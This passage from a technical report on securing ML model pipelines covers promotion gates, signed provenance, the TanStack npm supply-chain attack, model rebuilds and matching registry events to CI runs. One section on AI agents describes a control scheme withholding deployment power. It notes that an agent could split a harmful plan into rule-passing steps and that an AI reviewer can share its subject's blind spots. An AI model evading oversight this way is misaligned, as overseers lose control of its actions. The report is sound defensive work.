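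The company's response to a mismatch makes a large difference. In the replay, rerunning 10% of reused stages and declaring each missing input when it was found reduced the number of commits with stale reuse by at most 22%, because new files kept creating gaps. Adding all the imports after the first discovery reduced it by up to 55%, and adding them from the start reduced it by 87%.

### Separation of duties

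The fifth step enforces separation of duties, the rule that nobody may approve their own work. Software does not always enforce this rule by default. According to GitHub's *Actions* (2023), a required reviewer could previously start a workflow and then approve its deployment to a protected environment. GitHub added an option that prevents this, but an administrator has to turn it on.

GitHub's option compares the reviewer with the person who triggered the run, who may not have written the code. If a colleague's merge started run 2208, the data scientist who wrote commit 4be19c could still approve the result. The payments company's gate therefore also compares the approver with the author named in the repository's records. It should also look for signs that one person controls both accounts, such as an approval from a machine the reviewer has not used before.

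The rule is harder to apply when the approver is a program. Some companies let a service account, which is a login for a program, approve routine models whose test scores pass a threshold. The threshold then replaces the reviewer's judgement, so anyone who can change it is in effect an approver. If the fraud-scorer team could edit the threshold, the service account's approval would put a second name in the log without an independent check of the model. A company that allows automatic approval should not let the service account train or register models, and should require people outside the team to agree to any change in the approval rules.

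AI agents raise the same issue in a sharper form, because one agent might write the code, start the run, read the results and request the promotion. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes leaving an agent free to plan its work but giving it no power to carry out high-risk actions. An agent that wants to deploy to production would go through four steps:

1. It declares the action to a central service, which issues a random identifier for that request.
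2. It collects signed statements from the CI system, the code-review system and the security scanner. Each statement contains the identifier and an expiry time.
3. The central service verifies the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, then applies fixed rules. In the example these require passing tests, at least 80% test coverage, two approvals, no unresolved review comments and no serious security flaws.
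4. If the rules are satisfied, the service deploys the software itself or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so.

The agent cannot forge a statement without the signing key, and the identifier prevents it from reusing statements it collected for an earlier release. For example, it would be unable to promote version 42 of fraud-scorer using version 41's test report. However, the central service cannot check whether a signed statement is true, so a compromised scanner could still sign a favourable report for a bad release. Salfeld-Nebgen also acknowledges that an agent could break a harmful plan into steps that each satisfy the rules. The proposal has a working prototype, but the paper does not test it against attacks.

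A second AI agent is a doubtful substitute for a human reviewer. Two agents built on the same model may miss the same flaw, and an attacker who can plant misleading text for one to read can probably do the same to the other. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* says that starting a review in a fresh session can reduce an AI reviewer's bias towards its earlier conclusions, but does not make the reviewer independent of the organisation whose work it checks.

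### Emergency exceptions

The company can approve a rollback in advance so that an on-call engineer who needs to restore version 40 at night does not have to borrow an administrator's password. On the day version 41 goes live, the reviewer also signs an approval for the exact digests of version 40, valid for 30 days and only as a replacement for version 41. The on-call engineer can then trigger that rollback on their own but cannot use the approval to promote anything else.

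The gate still recomputes the digests and verifies the signatures, which takes seconds. It waives the 14-day limit on test results, since version 40's tests are a month old. It should also check a list of withdrawn versions, because going back to version 40 would be a mistake if the company had since found false labels in that version's training data. A reviewer examines the rollback the next morning.

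Sometimes the emergency requires a new model, for example when criminals find a weakness that versions 40 and 41 share. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* requires each exception to cover one exact artefact and to expire. If LiteLLM had made an exception for one named fix in October, instead of relaxing its approval rule for every release, the attacker would have had much less opportunity.

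A demonstration by SLSA (2025) shows how a narrow exception can work. Fritoto, a small open-source project, has a gate that blocks any release with a known security flaw. A scan finds two flaws, which the project planted for the demonstration. The release engineers sign a statement for each flaw explaining that nobody can exploit it in this program, and the gate then ignores only those two.

GitHub's Dependabot, a tool that proposes updates to the packages a project uses, now waits until a new version has been public for at least three days, which gives researchers time to notice malware. It proposes security fixes immediately. Any way to skip the wait is attractive to attackers, so GitHub has to control who can label a release as urgent.

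### Carrying the decision to deployment

The deployment job needs to know what the gate decided, but it would be wasteful to repeat every check. SLSA defines a signed record for this purpose, the verification summary attestation, which states that a named verifier checked an artefact against a named set of rules. For version 41 it might look like this, again shortened:

```
subject
  weights                sha256 7d1e…
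  input list             sha256 30ab…
  settings               sha256 94f2…
predicateType            SLSA verification summary, version 1
predicate
  verifier               payments company promotion gate
  timeVerified           the time of the gate's decision
  resourceUri            production address of fraud-scorer 41
  policy                 promotion rules, sha256 b07c…
  verificationResult     PASSED
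  verifiedLevels         SLSA_BUILD_LEVEL_3, FRAUD_TESTS_PASSED
```

SLSA lets companies add their own results, such as the last one here, as long as the name does not begin with "SLSA_". The deployment job must confirm seven things. A trusted key must have signed the summary, and that key must be allowed to sign for the verifier. The digests must match the files, and the record must be of the right type. The address must be the expected one, so that approval for a test environment doesn't count in production. The result must be "PASSED", and the levels must include those the company requires.

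SLSA's *Verification summary* adds that a producer can use these records to assure customers that it checked a release, without revealing its suppliers or pipeline details. The customer then relies entirely on the verifier. An attacker who controls the payments company's gate can issue a genuine summary for any model. The format doesn't include an expiry date, so the deployment job must set its own age limit for summaries.

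SLSA's demonstration produces a real summary for each of Fritoto's programs. Each summary records Build Level 2 for the program and Level 3 for the container image that built it, so a reader should check which artefact a level describes. The project's gate fetches its rules from the code repository so that a running build cannot alter them. Someone who can change the repository can still change the rules, and the demonstration relies on the repository's protections to prevent that.

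### Catching files swapped after approval

If an intruder swaps version 41's weights after approval, the new file's digest will not match the one in the summary. The difficulty is making sure something compares the two digests every time a server loads the model.

Many companies run their models on Kubernetes, which starts and manages containers across a group of machines. It can run checks before starting a container, and security teams often use these to verify the signature on the container's image. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, explains why these checks usually miss the model. In KServe, a widely used open-source system for running models on Kubernetes, a helper program normally downloads the weights after the checks have finished. The company may therefore have verified the software that runs fraud-scorer without verifying the weights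 it loads.

Kliukovkin proposes moving the check into the helper program, the last part of KServe that handles every downloaded byte. The company would write the expected digest into the deployment settings, and the helper would refuse any model that didn't match. The helper could also require a signature from an approved signer, which still helps when an attacker controls the storage bucket. Neither measure stops someone who can edit the deployment settings. When Kliukovkin published the paper in July 2026, KServe's developers were still reviewing the proposal.

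The check need not slow deployment much. In Kliukovkin's measurements, computing the digest while the model downloaded added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, whereas rereading the files afterwards added as much as 53%.

Another program in the same group of containers might still alter the model files after the helper verifies them. If only the model server restarts, Kubernetes does not run the helper again, so the server reloads the existing copy without a new check. A company can reduce the risk by giving the model server read-only access to the files and keeping other programs out of that group.

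Teams can also package the model as a container image. The image's digest then appears in the deployment settings, where Kubernetes can check it before starting anything. KServe has accepted Kliukovkin's code for loading models this way, but current signature-checking tools need custom configuration to detect such images.

### Blocking against availability

A gate that fails closed blocks a model's promotion when it cannot complete its checks, while one that fails open lets the model through. Failing closed is safer against attackers, who could otherwise get past the gate by disabling the signing service, but an ordinary outage can then delay a good release.

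Delaying a promotion usually does little harm, because the previous model keeps running. If the gate holds version 41 for a day, version 40 continues to score payments and the company misses slightly more fraud. A failed check on a restarting server is more serious, because that server may have no model to run. The payments company should keep a verified copy of the last approved release on separate storage and load it when the check fails. Then it can reject the suspicious file without stopping payments.

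Checking the evidence is fast. On a laptop, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's gate verified the evidence for nine mandatory tests in under half a millisecond and for 1,000 tests in about 45 milliseconds, not counting the time to run the tests. Producing the evidence takes longer. *From 0 to SLSA Level 3*, a set of slides from a conference of the software-security group OWASP, puts the added pipeline time at 30 to 90 seconds before tuning and about 15 seconds after, which hardly matters for a model that trains overnight.

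Mistaken holds will probably cause more trouble than slow checks. OWASP warns in its slides that missing attestations and signature errors appear as soon as a company starts enforcing checks, and recommends introducing enforcement one team at a time. The payments company could first record the gate's decisions for a few weeks without enforcing them, then fix the causes of the mistaken holds. Otherwise, engineers may learn to treat every hold as a fault in the gate and ask for an exception. Tan and colleagues plan to count both exceptions and false alarms for this reason.

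Reserving the strictest rules for riskier models can also limit the burden of checking. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reviewed 44 studies and found designs in which high-risk models need fairness tests and human approval while others go through fewer checks. The gate should set the risk level from the model's intended use rather than let the team choose it, since a team in a hurry has a reason to choose a lower level. They also found that few of the studies showed long-term use in production, so companies have little evidence on how often such gates stop a bad model or delay a good one.

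## When a compromised pipeline produces valid provenance

The payments company's promotion gate compares a model's signer, build platform and source repository with an allowed list. A malicious release can pass this check if attackers get inside the pipeline, as they did at TanStack, a collection of open-source libraries for building web applications. On 11 May 2026, they published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm, the main public catalogue of JavaScript packages. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that this took six minutes. According to the official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), the uploads used the project's legitimate release identity, and nobody had modified the release workflow. The packages had valid provenance with the right repository, workflow and branch.

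### How the attackers reached the release run

TanStack's own account, which appears in traeai's *Postmortem*, traces the attack to three weaknesses and concludes that the attackers needed all of them.

One of TanStack's workflows ran strangers' code with too much access. Anyone can copy an open-source repository, edit the copy and open a pull request asking the maintainers to merge the changes. TanStack's workflow built the code in each pull request to measure its effect on package size. GitHub can hold a new contributor's workflows until a maintainer approves them, but this workflow used a trigger that bypasses approval and runs it in the context of the main repository.

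The workflow also shared a cache with the release pipeline. TanStack kept downloaded packages there so later runs would not have to fetch them again. The workflow's author had given it read-only permissions because it handled untrusted code, but those permissions did not cover the cache. At 11:29 UTC on 11 May, the workflow saved a 1.1-gigabyte cache entry that contained the attackers' files. Two minutes later, the attackers removed all the changes from their pull request, closed it and deleted the branch, but the cache entry remained.

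Almost eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated change, and the release workflow loaded that entry. The workflow could request an identity token because TanStack used trusted publishing, in which a maintainer specifies which repository and workflow may publish a package to npm. npm exchanges the workflow's token for a short-lived publishing credential, so the project has no permanent password to steal. However, the attackers' code took the token from the machine's memory during the run and uploaded packages to npm directly.

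The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) also quotes a different explanation from the security company Endor Labs, which says TanStack's settings trusted the whole repository instead of one branch and workflow, so a run started by a stray commit could request the publishing token. TanStack's account fits the records better, because the provenance points to the release workflow on the main branch and the uploads happened during two release runs. But TanStack wrote its account on the day of the attack and had yet to confirm from the logs that the size-measuring workflow had used the cache as described.

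### Two failed runs that published packages

Two merges on the evening of 11 May each started a release run. TanStack's timeline gives these times, all in UTC:

| Event | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Run started | 19:15:44 | 19:16:22 |
| Malicious packages reached npm | 19:20:39 | 19:26:14 |
| Run ended | 19:20:47 | 19:26:20 |
| Final status | Failure | Failure |

The malicious code broke the project's tests, so both runs skipped their publishing step. But npm still received one set of packages eight seconds before the first run ended and a second set six seconds before the second run ended.

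The provenance looked like that of a normal release, but the CI log showed two failed releases. Failed releases are common, so someone who read only the log might have assumed that nothing had gone out. The provenance could not have recorded the failures, because the attackers obtained it before either run had finished. SLSA notes that standard tools for checking provenance also do not look up a run's final status.

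TanStack considers it lucky that the tests were broken. If they had passed, both runs might have succeeded, and the attack could have gone unnoticed for hours longer. TanStack had no alerts on its own publishing and learned of the attack from outside researchers. It says the researchers noticed within 20 minutes, but in its timeline the first public report came at about 19:50, nearly half an hour after the first upload. By about 21:00 the maintainers had checked all 295 of their packages. They could not withdraw most of the malicious versions themselves, because npm does not let publishers remove a version that other packages depend on.

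### The spread to AI companies

The malware was a worm. It collected passwords, cloud credentials and keys from machines that installed it, then published infected versions of other packages the victim maintained. The Hacker News cites a count of more than 170 affected packages across npm and PyPI. They included packages from Mistral AI, which develops language models, and Guardrails AI, whose software checks the output of such models.

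Mistral (2026) found that the attack involved a developer's infected device and did not affect the company's infrastructure. The compromised packages were kits that programmers use to call Mistral's models from their own software. Nine malicious versions on npm did not work because they referred to a missing file. Version 2.4.6 on PyPI stole credentials from Linux machines when a program loaded it, and was available for roughly three hours.

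The malware also reached two OpenAI employees' devices and took a limited set of credentials from internal code repositories, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). Those repositories held the certificates that OpenAI uses to sign its apps. OpenAI found no malware signed with the certificates, but it replaced them and asked Mac users to update by 12 June. The company had been introducing settings that delay the installation of newly published packages, but the two devices did not have them yet. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* reports that outside investigators found no tampering in the code Grafana delivers to users. As in the March attacks, the known damage was to packages and credentials, and neither Mistral nor OpenAI reported a change to a model.

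### The dispute over the SLSA level

On the day of the attack, Kurmi (2026), a researcher at the security company StepSecurity, wrote that the malicious packages had valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance. The Hacker News quoted the claim, and SC Media repeated it. If it were true, SLSA's highest Build level would have failed at its main purpose of isolating runs from each other and keeping signing keys away from the build steps.

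The SLSA project said that the signatures were valid but that reports of the attack gave the wrong SLSA level. npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, which does not require isolation. According to SLSA, the attack broke three Level 3 rules: one run planted false entries in another's cache, the build could access the signing identity, and an earlier run influenced a later run's environment. SLSA concluded that a platform meeting Level 3 would have blocked this attack route.

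SLSA made this distinction before the attack. *Bringing improved supply chain security to the Node.js ecosystem* (SLSA, 2023) rated npm's provenance at Level 2 three years earlier. GitHub gives the same rating to the attestations that its hosted machines produce by default, and says that Level 3 needs a shared workflow for generating provenance. In its specification, SLSA also tells users to assess whether a platform can withstand contributors who copy a repository, change the copy and run builds from it, as TanStack's attackers did.

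The mistake was easy to make because a provenance record does not include its level. TanStack's records listed GitHub's hosted machines as the builder, and a user has to look up how far to trust that builder.

SLSA's claim that Level 3 would have stopped the attack is sound for a platform that meets every Level 3 requirement. The platform has to protect the build cache as well as separate signing from the build. The Node.js builder that SLSA announced in 2023 runs the build on one virtual machine and signs the provenance on another, which keeps the signing identity away from the build. But if the build machine loaded a poisoned cache, the attackers' code could alter the package there, and the other machine would sign a true record of a malicious package.

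Level 3 also protects only users who reject packages without it. npm does not require Level 3, so an attacker with a publishing credential could release a package with weaker provenance, or none, and many people would install it.

SLSA's reply is less clear about Level 2. One passage describes the platform signing the provenance from its own control system, while another describes Level 2 builders generating it inside the build environment. The second description fits TanStack, where the attackers' code used the run's token to get the signature. A reader who relied on the first might expect more protection than npm's provenance gave.

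### Malicious code inside a trusted run

By SLSA's own account, once an attacker's code runs inside a trusted workflow, no rule applied to the resulting attestation can make the build safe. The unsafe workflow trigger that let the attackers into TanStack is also outside SLSA's scope.

Two later attacks show how much this concession covers. On 4 August 2026, an attacker hijacked a GitHub account that controlled keyv, a caching package with about 127 million downloads a week. The attacker added malicious code to the main branch and made a release with valid provenance. SC Media's *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm* reports that the worm reached more than 1,280 packages within hours.

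On 9 September, an attacker used a maintainer's account to release a malicious version of dforge-mcp, a package that connects AI models to other software. The attacker first changed the release workflow to run on any change to the main branch, and 14 minutes later rewrote it to publish without a person present. The malicious release was the latest version for about 35 minutes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* cites the security company CloudSEK's point that provenance shows where an artefact was built, but not whether its source was trustworthy.

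Build Level 3 would not have stopped either attack, because an isolated platform would still have built the malicious code. Mandatory review by a second person would have been a better defence, although LiteLLM's attacker got past such a rule in October with two stolen tokens. Investigators of the dforge-mcp attack used the provenance to find the attacker's commit. At TanStack, the commits that started the two runs were legitimate, so reading them would not have revealed the malware.

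Fraud-scorer could have the same problem with no failed run to reveal it. Suppose its release pipeline shares a cache of Python packages with the workflow that tests proposed changes. Malware on a contractor's laptop opens a pull request, and the test workflow saves an altered training library in the cache. The next release run loads that library and trains version 43 to give one merchant's payments low scores. The run succeeds, its provenance records a reviewed commit, and the model does well on ordinary test payments. Only the altered library's digest would show the problem, and the provenance may not include that digest.

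### Keeping runs and credentials apart

GitHub changed two of the features that TanStack's attackers relied on. GitHub reports that since June 2026 workflows with less trusted triggers can no longer freely modify the cache that other workflows use. In the same month, its standard component for fetching code stopped fetching strangers' code under commonly exploited triggers, unless a project turns that protection off. If TanStack is right that the attackers needed all three weaknesses, either change alone would have stopped the attack.

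Trusted workflows can still write to the cache, so a compromised tool in one of them could poison it for others. Careful naming of cache entries does not prevent this. TanStack's pipeline computed each entry's name from its list of package versions, but the attackers could save false contents under the right name. SLSA's preferred design derives the name from everything that went into the entry and requires the platform to enforce this.

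A simpler option for the payments company is to start every release run with an empty cache and check each package against a known digest. Fraud-scorer trains overnight, so a slower start would do little harm. A company with too much data to prepare afresh for every run could reuse the prepared data after checking its digest against the data job's signed record.

The company should also keep its registry and signing credentials out of the training job. A small, separate job could receive the weights, compute their digest, sign the manifest and register the model. Malware in the training job could still alter version 43's weights, but it could not register a second model or sign a false test report.

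GitHub's staged publishing, introduced in May 2026, applies a similar separation to npm. A pipeline can upload a package, but users cannot install it until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. TanStack's 84 versions would have required approval, and the maintainers would have had good reason to refuse after two failed runs. But the feature is optional. A maintainer who routinely approves 42 packages at a time also may not examine each one.

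Another GitHub change, planned for npm version 12, will stop packages from running scripts during installation unless the user allows it. This will remove a common way for worms to spread. It would not have stopped Mistral's PyPI package or the malicious dforge-mcp release, because both ran their code only when someone used them.

Isolation would not fix a separate flaw found in trusted publishing. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) explains that npm identified each trusted repository by name and ignored its permanent number. If a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, a stranger could take the old name and publish the package with valid provenance. The security company Bloom reported the flaw in June, and it is unknown whether anyone exploited it. On 2 October, GitHub announced a fix that ties a package to the repository's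 permanent identity after the first successful release, but did not make clear whether the fix covers older configurations. The payments company's allowed list should therefore include the permanent number of fraud-scorer's repository as well as its name.

TanStack rewrote the vulnerable workflow, emptied its caches and pinned the outside components its pipelines use to exact versions. It also considered accepting pull requests only by invitation, according to Masiero's *After cyberattacks*. That would keep strangers' code out of its workflows but make it harder for new people to contribute.

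### Rebuilding a model independently

Another defence is to have an independent party repeat the build. SLSA describes rebuilders, who build the same source on their own machines and publish the results. They do not share the original pipeline's cache, so the files that attackers planted at TanStack would not have reached them. Comparing a clean rebuild with the official package would have exposed the difference. This would not have worked for keyv, because the malicious code was in the repository and both builds would have included it.

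The comparison works best when a build is reproducible, meaning that the same inputs always give the same bytes. Training on GPUs often fails this test because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition matters. Suppose a machine keeps four significant digits and has to add 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4:

(1,000 + 0.4) + 0.4 → 1,000 + 0.4 → 1,000

1,000 + (0.4 + 0.4) → 1,000 + 0.8 → 1,001

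A GPU may add the parts of a large sum in a different order each time, and changing the type or number of GPUs can also change the order. Training libraries offer settings that fix the order of many operations, usually with some loss of speed, but the results may still differ on other hardware or with another version of the software.

Published descriptions often leave out details that a rebuilder needs. Liu and Tsai found this in 2026 even for quantising, which is far simpler than training. To repeat a training run, a rebuilder would need the kind of records that Tan and colleagues proposed in 2026, and perhaps a log of rounding decisions like the one in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*.

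Comparing two models' accuracy, or checking that their weights are close, could miss a backdoor or the kind of small change that Liu and Tsai hid, so neither check is a safe substitute for a byte-for-byte comparison.

For fraud-scorer, a full rebuild is realistic. The security team could train each release candidate a second time on a separate machine with the same type of GPU, the same seeds and freshly downloaded packages. If the digests matched, a poisoned cache in the release pipeline could not have changed the model. The team would first have to make uncompromised runs match reliably, or it would have to investigate mismatches caused only by rounding errors.

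A company with a much larger model could repeat only part of the training. Suppose a run saves its full state at 100 evenly spaced points, and an auditor repeats five segments chosen at random. This takes about 5% of the original compute. If an altered library changed the result of every segment, repeating any one of them would reveal the change. If an attacker interfered with only one segment, the auditor would have a 5% chance of picking it. Both conclusions assume that honest repeats match exactly.

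Data preparation is usually easier to repeat than training, because it can run on ordinary processors in a fixed order. A second copy of fraud-scorer's data job, run on the same payment records, should produce the digest a60f. A mismatch would expose poisoned data in a cache before the company started training.

### What hardware attestation adds

Hardware attestation that measured only the program that started the run would have done little at TanStack. On a system such as Atlas, the Intel Labs prototype, a run could start with the right program and then load a poisoned library from the cache. The startup measurement would still be correct, and the attackers' code would be inside the protected environment along with the training data and any tokens.

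To prevent this, the measured program would have to check the digest of every library and data file against a signed list before loading it, and refuse any file whose digest is not on the list. Someone would still have to keep malicious libraries off that list.

Attestation is more useful against the people who run the machines. According to SLSA, Build Level 3 does not cover compromise of the platform, for example by a malicious insider. If the payments company trained fraud-scorer on a rented GPU cluster, attestation could expose an operator who substituted different training code.

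A company could also use attestation to protect its signing key. A key service would release the key only to a small signing program that runs separately from the training code and has the expected measurement. Malware in the training job would then have no signing key to steal, but it could still alter the weights before the program signed them.

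## Matching pipeline events to promotion events

Comparing TanStack's provenance with its CI log could have revealed that two failed runs had published packages. Event correlation makes such comparisons routine by joining records from separate logs and checking whether they agree.

Every promotion in a model registry should have exactly one explanation in the pipeline's records. Version 41 of fraud-scorer meets this requirement because run 2208 trained it from commit 4be19c, tested it and signed it, and a reviewer approved those exact files. If a promotion has no explanation, someone may have attacked the pipeline, or a colleague may have registered an old model by hand. Two runs that list the same weights as their output also warrant investigation. They may be harmless repeats of one build, but SLSA lets a run list any file as its output, so somebody could use a second run to make a file's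 history look better than it is.

Every promotion needs a matching run, but a run can match several promotions or none. An on-call engineer who brings back version 40, for example, promotes the model from the same run again, while many good runs lead to no promotion because their models do worse than the current one. Models trained elsewhere also need a matching run. The company can provide one by putting each model through an import run, which records the digests, runs the tests and registers the model.

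A promotion gate already makes most of these comparisons before it lets a model through. Matching the logs afterwards can catch promotions that bypassed the gate, such as one by an administrator with direct registry access, and incorrect decisions by the gate. The payments company should therefore run its matcher as a separate program, under an account that can read the logs and model files but not change them.

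### Events to collect

The matcher needs records of run starts, step results, signing, writes to model storage, registration, approval, promotion and deployment. Every product has its own names for these. GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization* lists the ones that describe runs:

| GitHub event | What it records |
|---|---|
| `workflows.created_workflow_run` | The start of a run, with its identifier, branch, commit and the account that started it |
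| `workflows.prepared_workflow_job` | The start of one job, with its workflow file, its machine and the secrets it received |
| `workflows.approve_workflow_job` | A reviewer's approval of a job |
| `workflows.completed_workflow_run` | The end of a run, with its result and attempt number |
| `workflows.delete_workflow_run` | The deletion of a run's record |

Events for run starts, run ends and job starts do not appear on the web page for GitHub's audit log. A company has to export them, stream them to another system or fetch them through GitHub's API. An investigator who only browses the page could see that someone deleted a run without seeing that it ever started. GitHub (2021) limited the run events to its Enterprise plan when it introduced them.

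The audit log has no event for the end of a job, so the matcher has to read the step results from the run's own record. It can't rely on the overall result, because a run can succeed even though GitHub skipped one of its jobs. The matcher also has to check the attempt number, because GitHub keeps the same run identifier when someone reruns a failed run. Otherwise, it might treat weights from the failed first attempt as the output of the successful second one.

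GitHub also records whether a bot or an AI agent started a run. Its approval event has no such field, so the company needs its own list of which accounts belong to people.

The registry's side of the story varies more between products:

| Product | Storage write | Registration | Approval or promotion | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLflow, open source | Depends on the storage service | `model_version.created` | `model_version_alias.created` | None |
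| Databricks, older workspace registry | `writeArtifact` | `createModelVersion` | `approveTransitionRequest`, `transitionModelVersionStage` | `updateServingEndpoint` |
| Databricks, Unity Catalog | `generateTemporaryModelVersionCredential` | `createModelVersion`, `finalizeModelVersion` | `setRegisteredModelAlias` | `updateServingEndpoint` |
| SageMaker | `PutObject` | `CreateModelPackage` | `UpdateModelPackage` | `CreateEndpoint`, `UpdateEndpoint` |
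| Azure Machine Learning | `PutBlob` | `MODELS/WRITE` | `MODELS/WRITE` | `ONLINEENDPOINTS/DEPLOYMENTS/WRITE` |
| Vertex AI | `storage.objects.create` | `UploadModel` | `MergeVersionAliases` | `DeployModel` |

The SageMaker names are calls that AWS records in CloudTrail, its log of activity in a customer's account. The Azure names in capitals are the ends of longer strings that begin with MICROSOFT.MACHINELEARNINGSERVICES/WORKSPACES. Vertex AI is Google Cloud's machine-learning platform.

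An event's name is not always enough to identify a promotion. `UpdateModelPackage` can also record an edit to a description, so the matcher has to check whether the approval status changed. In Azure, the same write event can record a new model or a new tag on an existing one. Databricks' *Audit log reference* describes `transitionModelVersionStage` as a request to list open approvals, but this looks like a mistake, because the event's parameters include a version and a stage to move it to.

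Some deployment events should count as promotions. Databricks' `updateServingEndpoint` lists the models that a live service uses and the share of traffic each one gets. Someone could use it to send a tenth of payments to version 42 while the "champion" alias still pointed at version 41.

MLflow reports registry changes through webhooks, which are messages it sends to an address the company chooses. According to MLflow's *Webhooks*, the feature is experimental and works only when MLflow keeps its metadata in an SQL database. The example message for a new version gives the address of the files and the MLflow run identifier, but not the person who made the change. To check who promoted a model, the company would have to combine the message with the server's access log. The list of events omits MLflow's old stages, so a team that still promotes models by moving them to Production would get no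 message. It includes new prompt versions and prompt aliases, which would let a company apply the same matching to a chatbot's system prompt.

Databricks' older registry has the most useful record of approvals. It logs a request to change a model's stage, its approval and the change itself as separate events and records the user for each, so a change without an approval is easy to spot. It also labels changes that the system makes as a side effect, such as archiving the previous version, so the matcher can ignore them. Unity Catalog's alias event gives only the model, alias and version, so evidence of approval has to come from elsewhere, such as a signed approval from the reviewer.

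To find signing events, the matcher can read the transparency log if the company uses keyless signatures. A cloud key service can also log each use of a stored key. AWS's key service, for instance, records signing calls in CloudTrail with the event name `Sign`.

The biggest gap is that neither the GitHub events nor the Databricks events include a digest of the model. MLflow's example message has none either, and SageMaker's ETag is optional. The company therefore has to supply the digest, which is the one value that ties a run to a promotion. The pipeline's provenance lists the output digests next to the run identifier. The matcher can read the files stored in the registry as soon as a promotion event arrives and compute their digest.

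### The matching procedure

In outline, the matcher works like this:

```
for each promotion P:
    digest   = digest of the files now stored for P.version
    approval = signed approval for P.version

    if approval is missing:
        alert NO_APPROVAL
    else if approval.digest differs from digest:
        alert FILES_CHANGED

    runs = all runs that list digest as an output
    if runs is empty:
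        alert NO_RUN
        go to the next promotion
    if runs contains more than one run:
        alert SEVERAL_RUNS

    for each run in runs:
        if a required step did not succeed before P.time:
            alert STEP_NOT_PASSED
        if run has no attestation for digest:
            alert UNSIGNED_RUN
        else if the signature or signer is wrong:
            alert BAD_ATTESTATION
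        if the repository, workflow or commit is unexpected:
            alert WRONG_SOURCE
        if the approver is not independent of run:
            alert NOT_INDEPENDENT
```

Here "digest" means a single digest for the whole signed manifest, so a change to fraud-scorer's cut-off would count as a change to its files. The search for runs covers outputs in both ordinary run logs and attestations. If it covered only attestations, an unsigned run would look the same as no run, and the two call for different responses.

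For fraud-scorer, the required steps are data preparation, training, evaluation and signing. The expected repository is the one with the company's permanent repository number, which GitHub includes in its run events. The expected commit is one that a colleague reviewed and merged into the main branch. An approver is independent if they did not write the commit, start the run or ask for the promotion.

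Each failed condition has its own alert because the likely causes differ. A reasonable starting point for severity would be:

| Alert | Severity | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| FILES_CHANGED | Critical | Production may be using files that nobody approved |
| NO_RUN | Critical | Nothing shows where the model came from |
| BAD_ATTESTATION | Critical | Someone may have forged or altered the evidence |
| WRONG_SOURCE | Critical for an unknown repository, high for an unreviewed commit | A lookalike repository is hard to explain innocently |
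| STEP_NOT_PASSED | High | The model may have failed its tests |
| NO_APPROVAL | High | Someone may have promoted the model without the right to do so |
| NOT_INDEPENDENT | Medium | The promotion broke a rule, but the model may still be sound |
| UNSIGNED_RUN | Medium | An outage of the signing service is a common cause |
| SEVERAL_RUNS | Low | Somebody may simply have repeated a build |

The matcher should group its alerts by promotion so that responders see related problems together. They might leave an unsigned run until morning, but they should review it immediately if its model went into production with only the code author's approval.

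The check should also run whenever a server loads the model, and once a night for every version in use, because an attacker could replace the files after the promotion passes or delete the record of the pipeline run it was matched to.

Databricks strongly discourages customers from moving its audit data off the platform because the data can reveal sensitive details. A company that uses Databricks could instead copy GitHub's run events into it and match them to promotion events there. Databricks records Unity Catalog events at the account level, with 0 in the main workspace field and the real workspace number in the request parameters. A query that filters on the main field could therefore return nothing even if there was activity.

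### Four versions of fraud-scorer

Suppose the payments company is still trying out its promotion gate, which records decisions without enforcing them. Over a few weeks it promotes four versions. (Versions 42 and 43 have a different history here from the one in earlier examples.) The table shows the digests of the weights only:

| Version | Run named in the registry | Run ended | Result | Digest from the run | Digest approved | Digest at promotion | Promoted |
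|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 2208 | 06:10 | Success | 7d1e | 7d1e | 7d1e | 10:30 |
| 42 | 2231 | 06:05 | Success | b8d4 | 9f03 | 9f03 | 10:20 |
| 43 | 2240 | 05:40 | Failure | c41a | c41a | c41a | 11:15 |
| 44 | 2252 | 06:20 | Success | 5b9e | 5b9e | e07a | 10:45 |

Version 41 passes every check.

Version 42 of the fraud-scorer model came from a laptop. Run 2231 trained a fraud-scorer model that morning, but that model scored worse than version 41 and nobody registered it. Someone then uploaded different weights as version 42 and entered run 2231 as their origin. The reviewer read that run's test report without noticing that it described another file. The matcher raises NO_RUN because no run lists version 42's file, 9f03, as an output.

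Run 2240 trained the weights for version 43 and signed a provenance record for them. The model then failed evaluation because it missed too much fraud, and the run ended in failure. Somebody registered the weights by hand anyway, with an older test report attached. The signature is valid and all three digests agree, but the matcher also checks the evaluation job's result, so it raises STEP_NOT_PASSED.

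Version 44 was a good model when the reviewer approved it. Before the promotion, someone with access to the storage bucket replaced the weights without changing the registry entry. The matcher raises FILES_CHANGED, and also NO_RUN because no run produced e07a. If the intruder had instead restored the files of the outdated version 38, the matcher would raise only FILES_CHANGED, because a run produced those files. This difference would give an investigator an early clue about what the new files are.

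A simpler join would miss some of these problems:

| What the company compares | Version 42 | Version 43 | Version 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model name only | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Model name, plus a successful run in the past 24 hours | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Run identifier in the registry, plus that run's result | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Digest only | Caught | Missed | Caught |
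| Digest, plus the results of the matching run's steps | Caught | Caught | Caught |

Joining on the name fails because fraud-scorer has runs every day. Adding a time limit does little to help because the company retests its live model every night, so there is nearly always a recent successful run to pair with a promotion, even for version 43, whose own run failed. Joining on the run identifier works better, but it fails if someone enters a false one.

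Time is still useful as a second condition, because tests that finished after the promotion cannot have informed the decision to promote, even if they passed.

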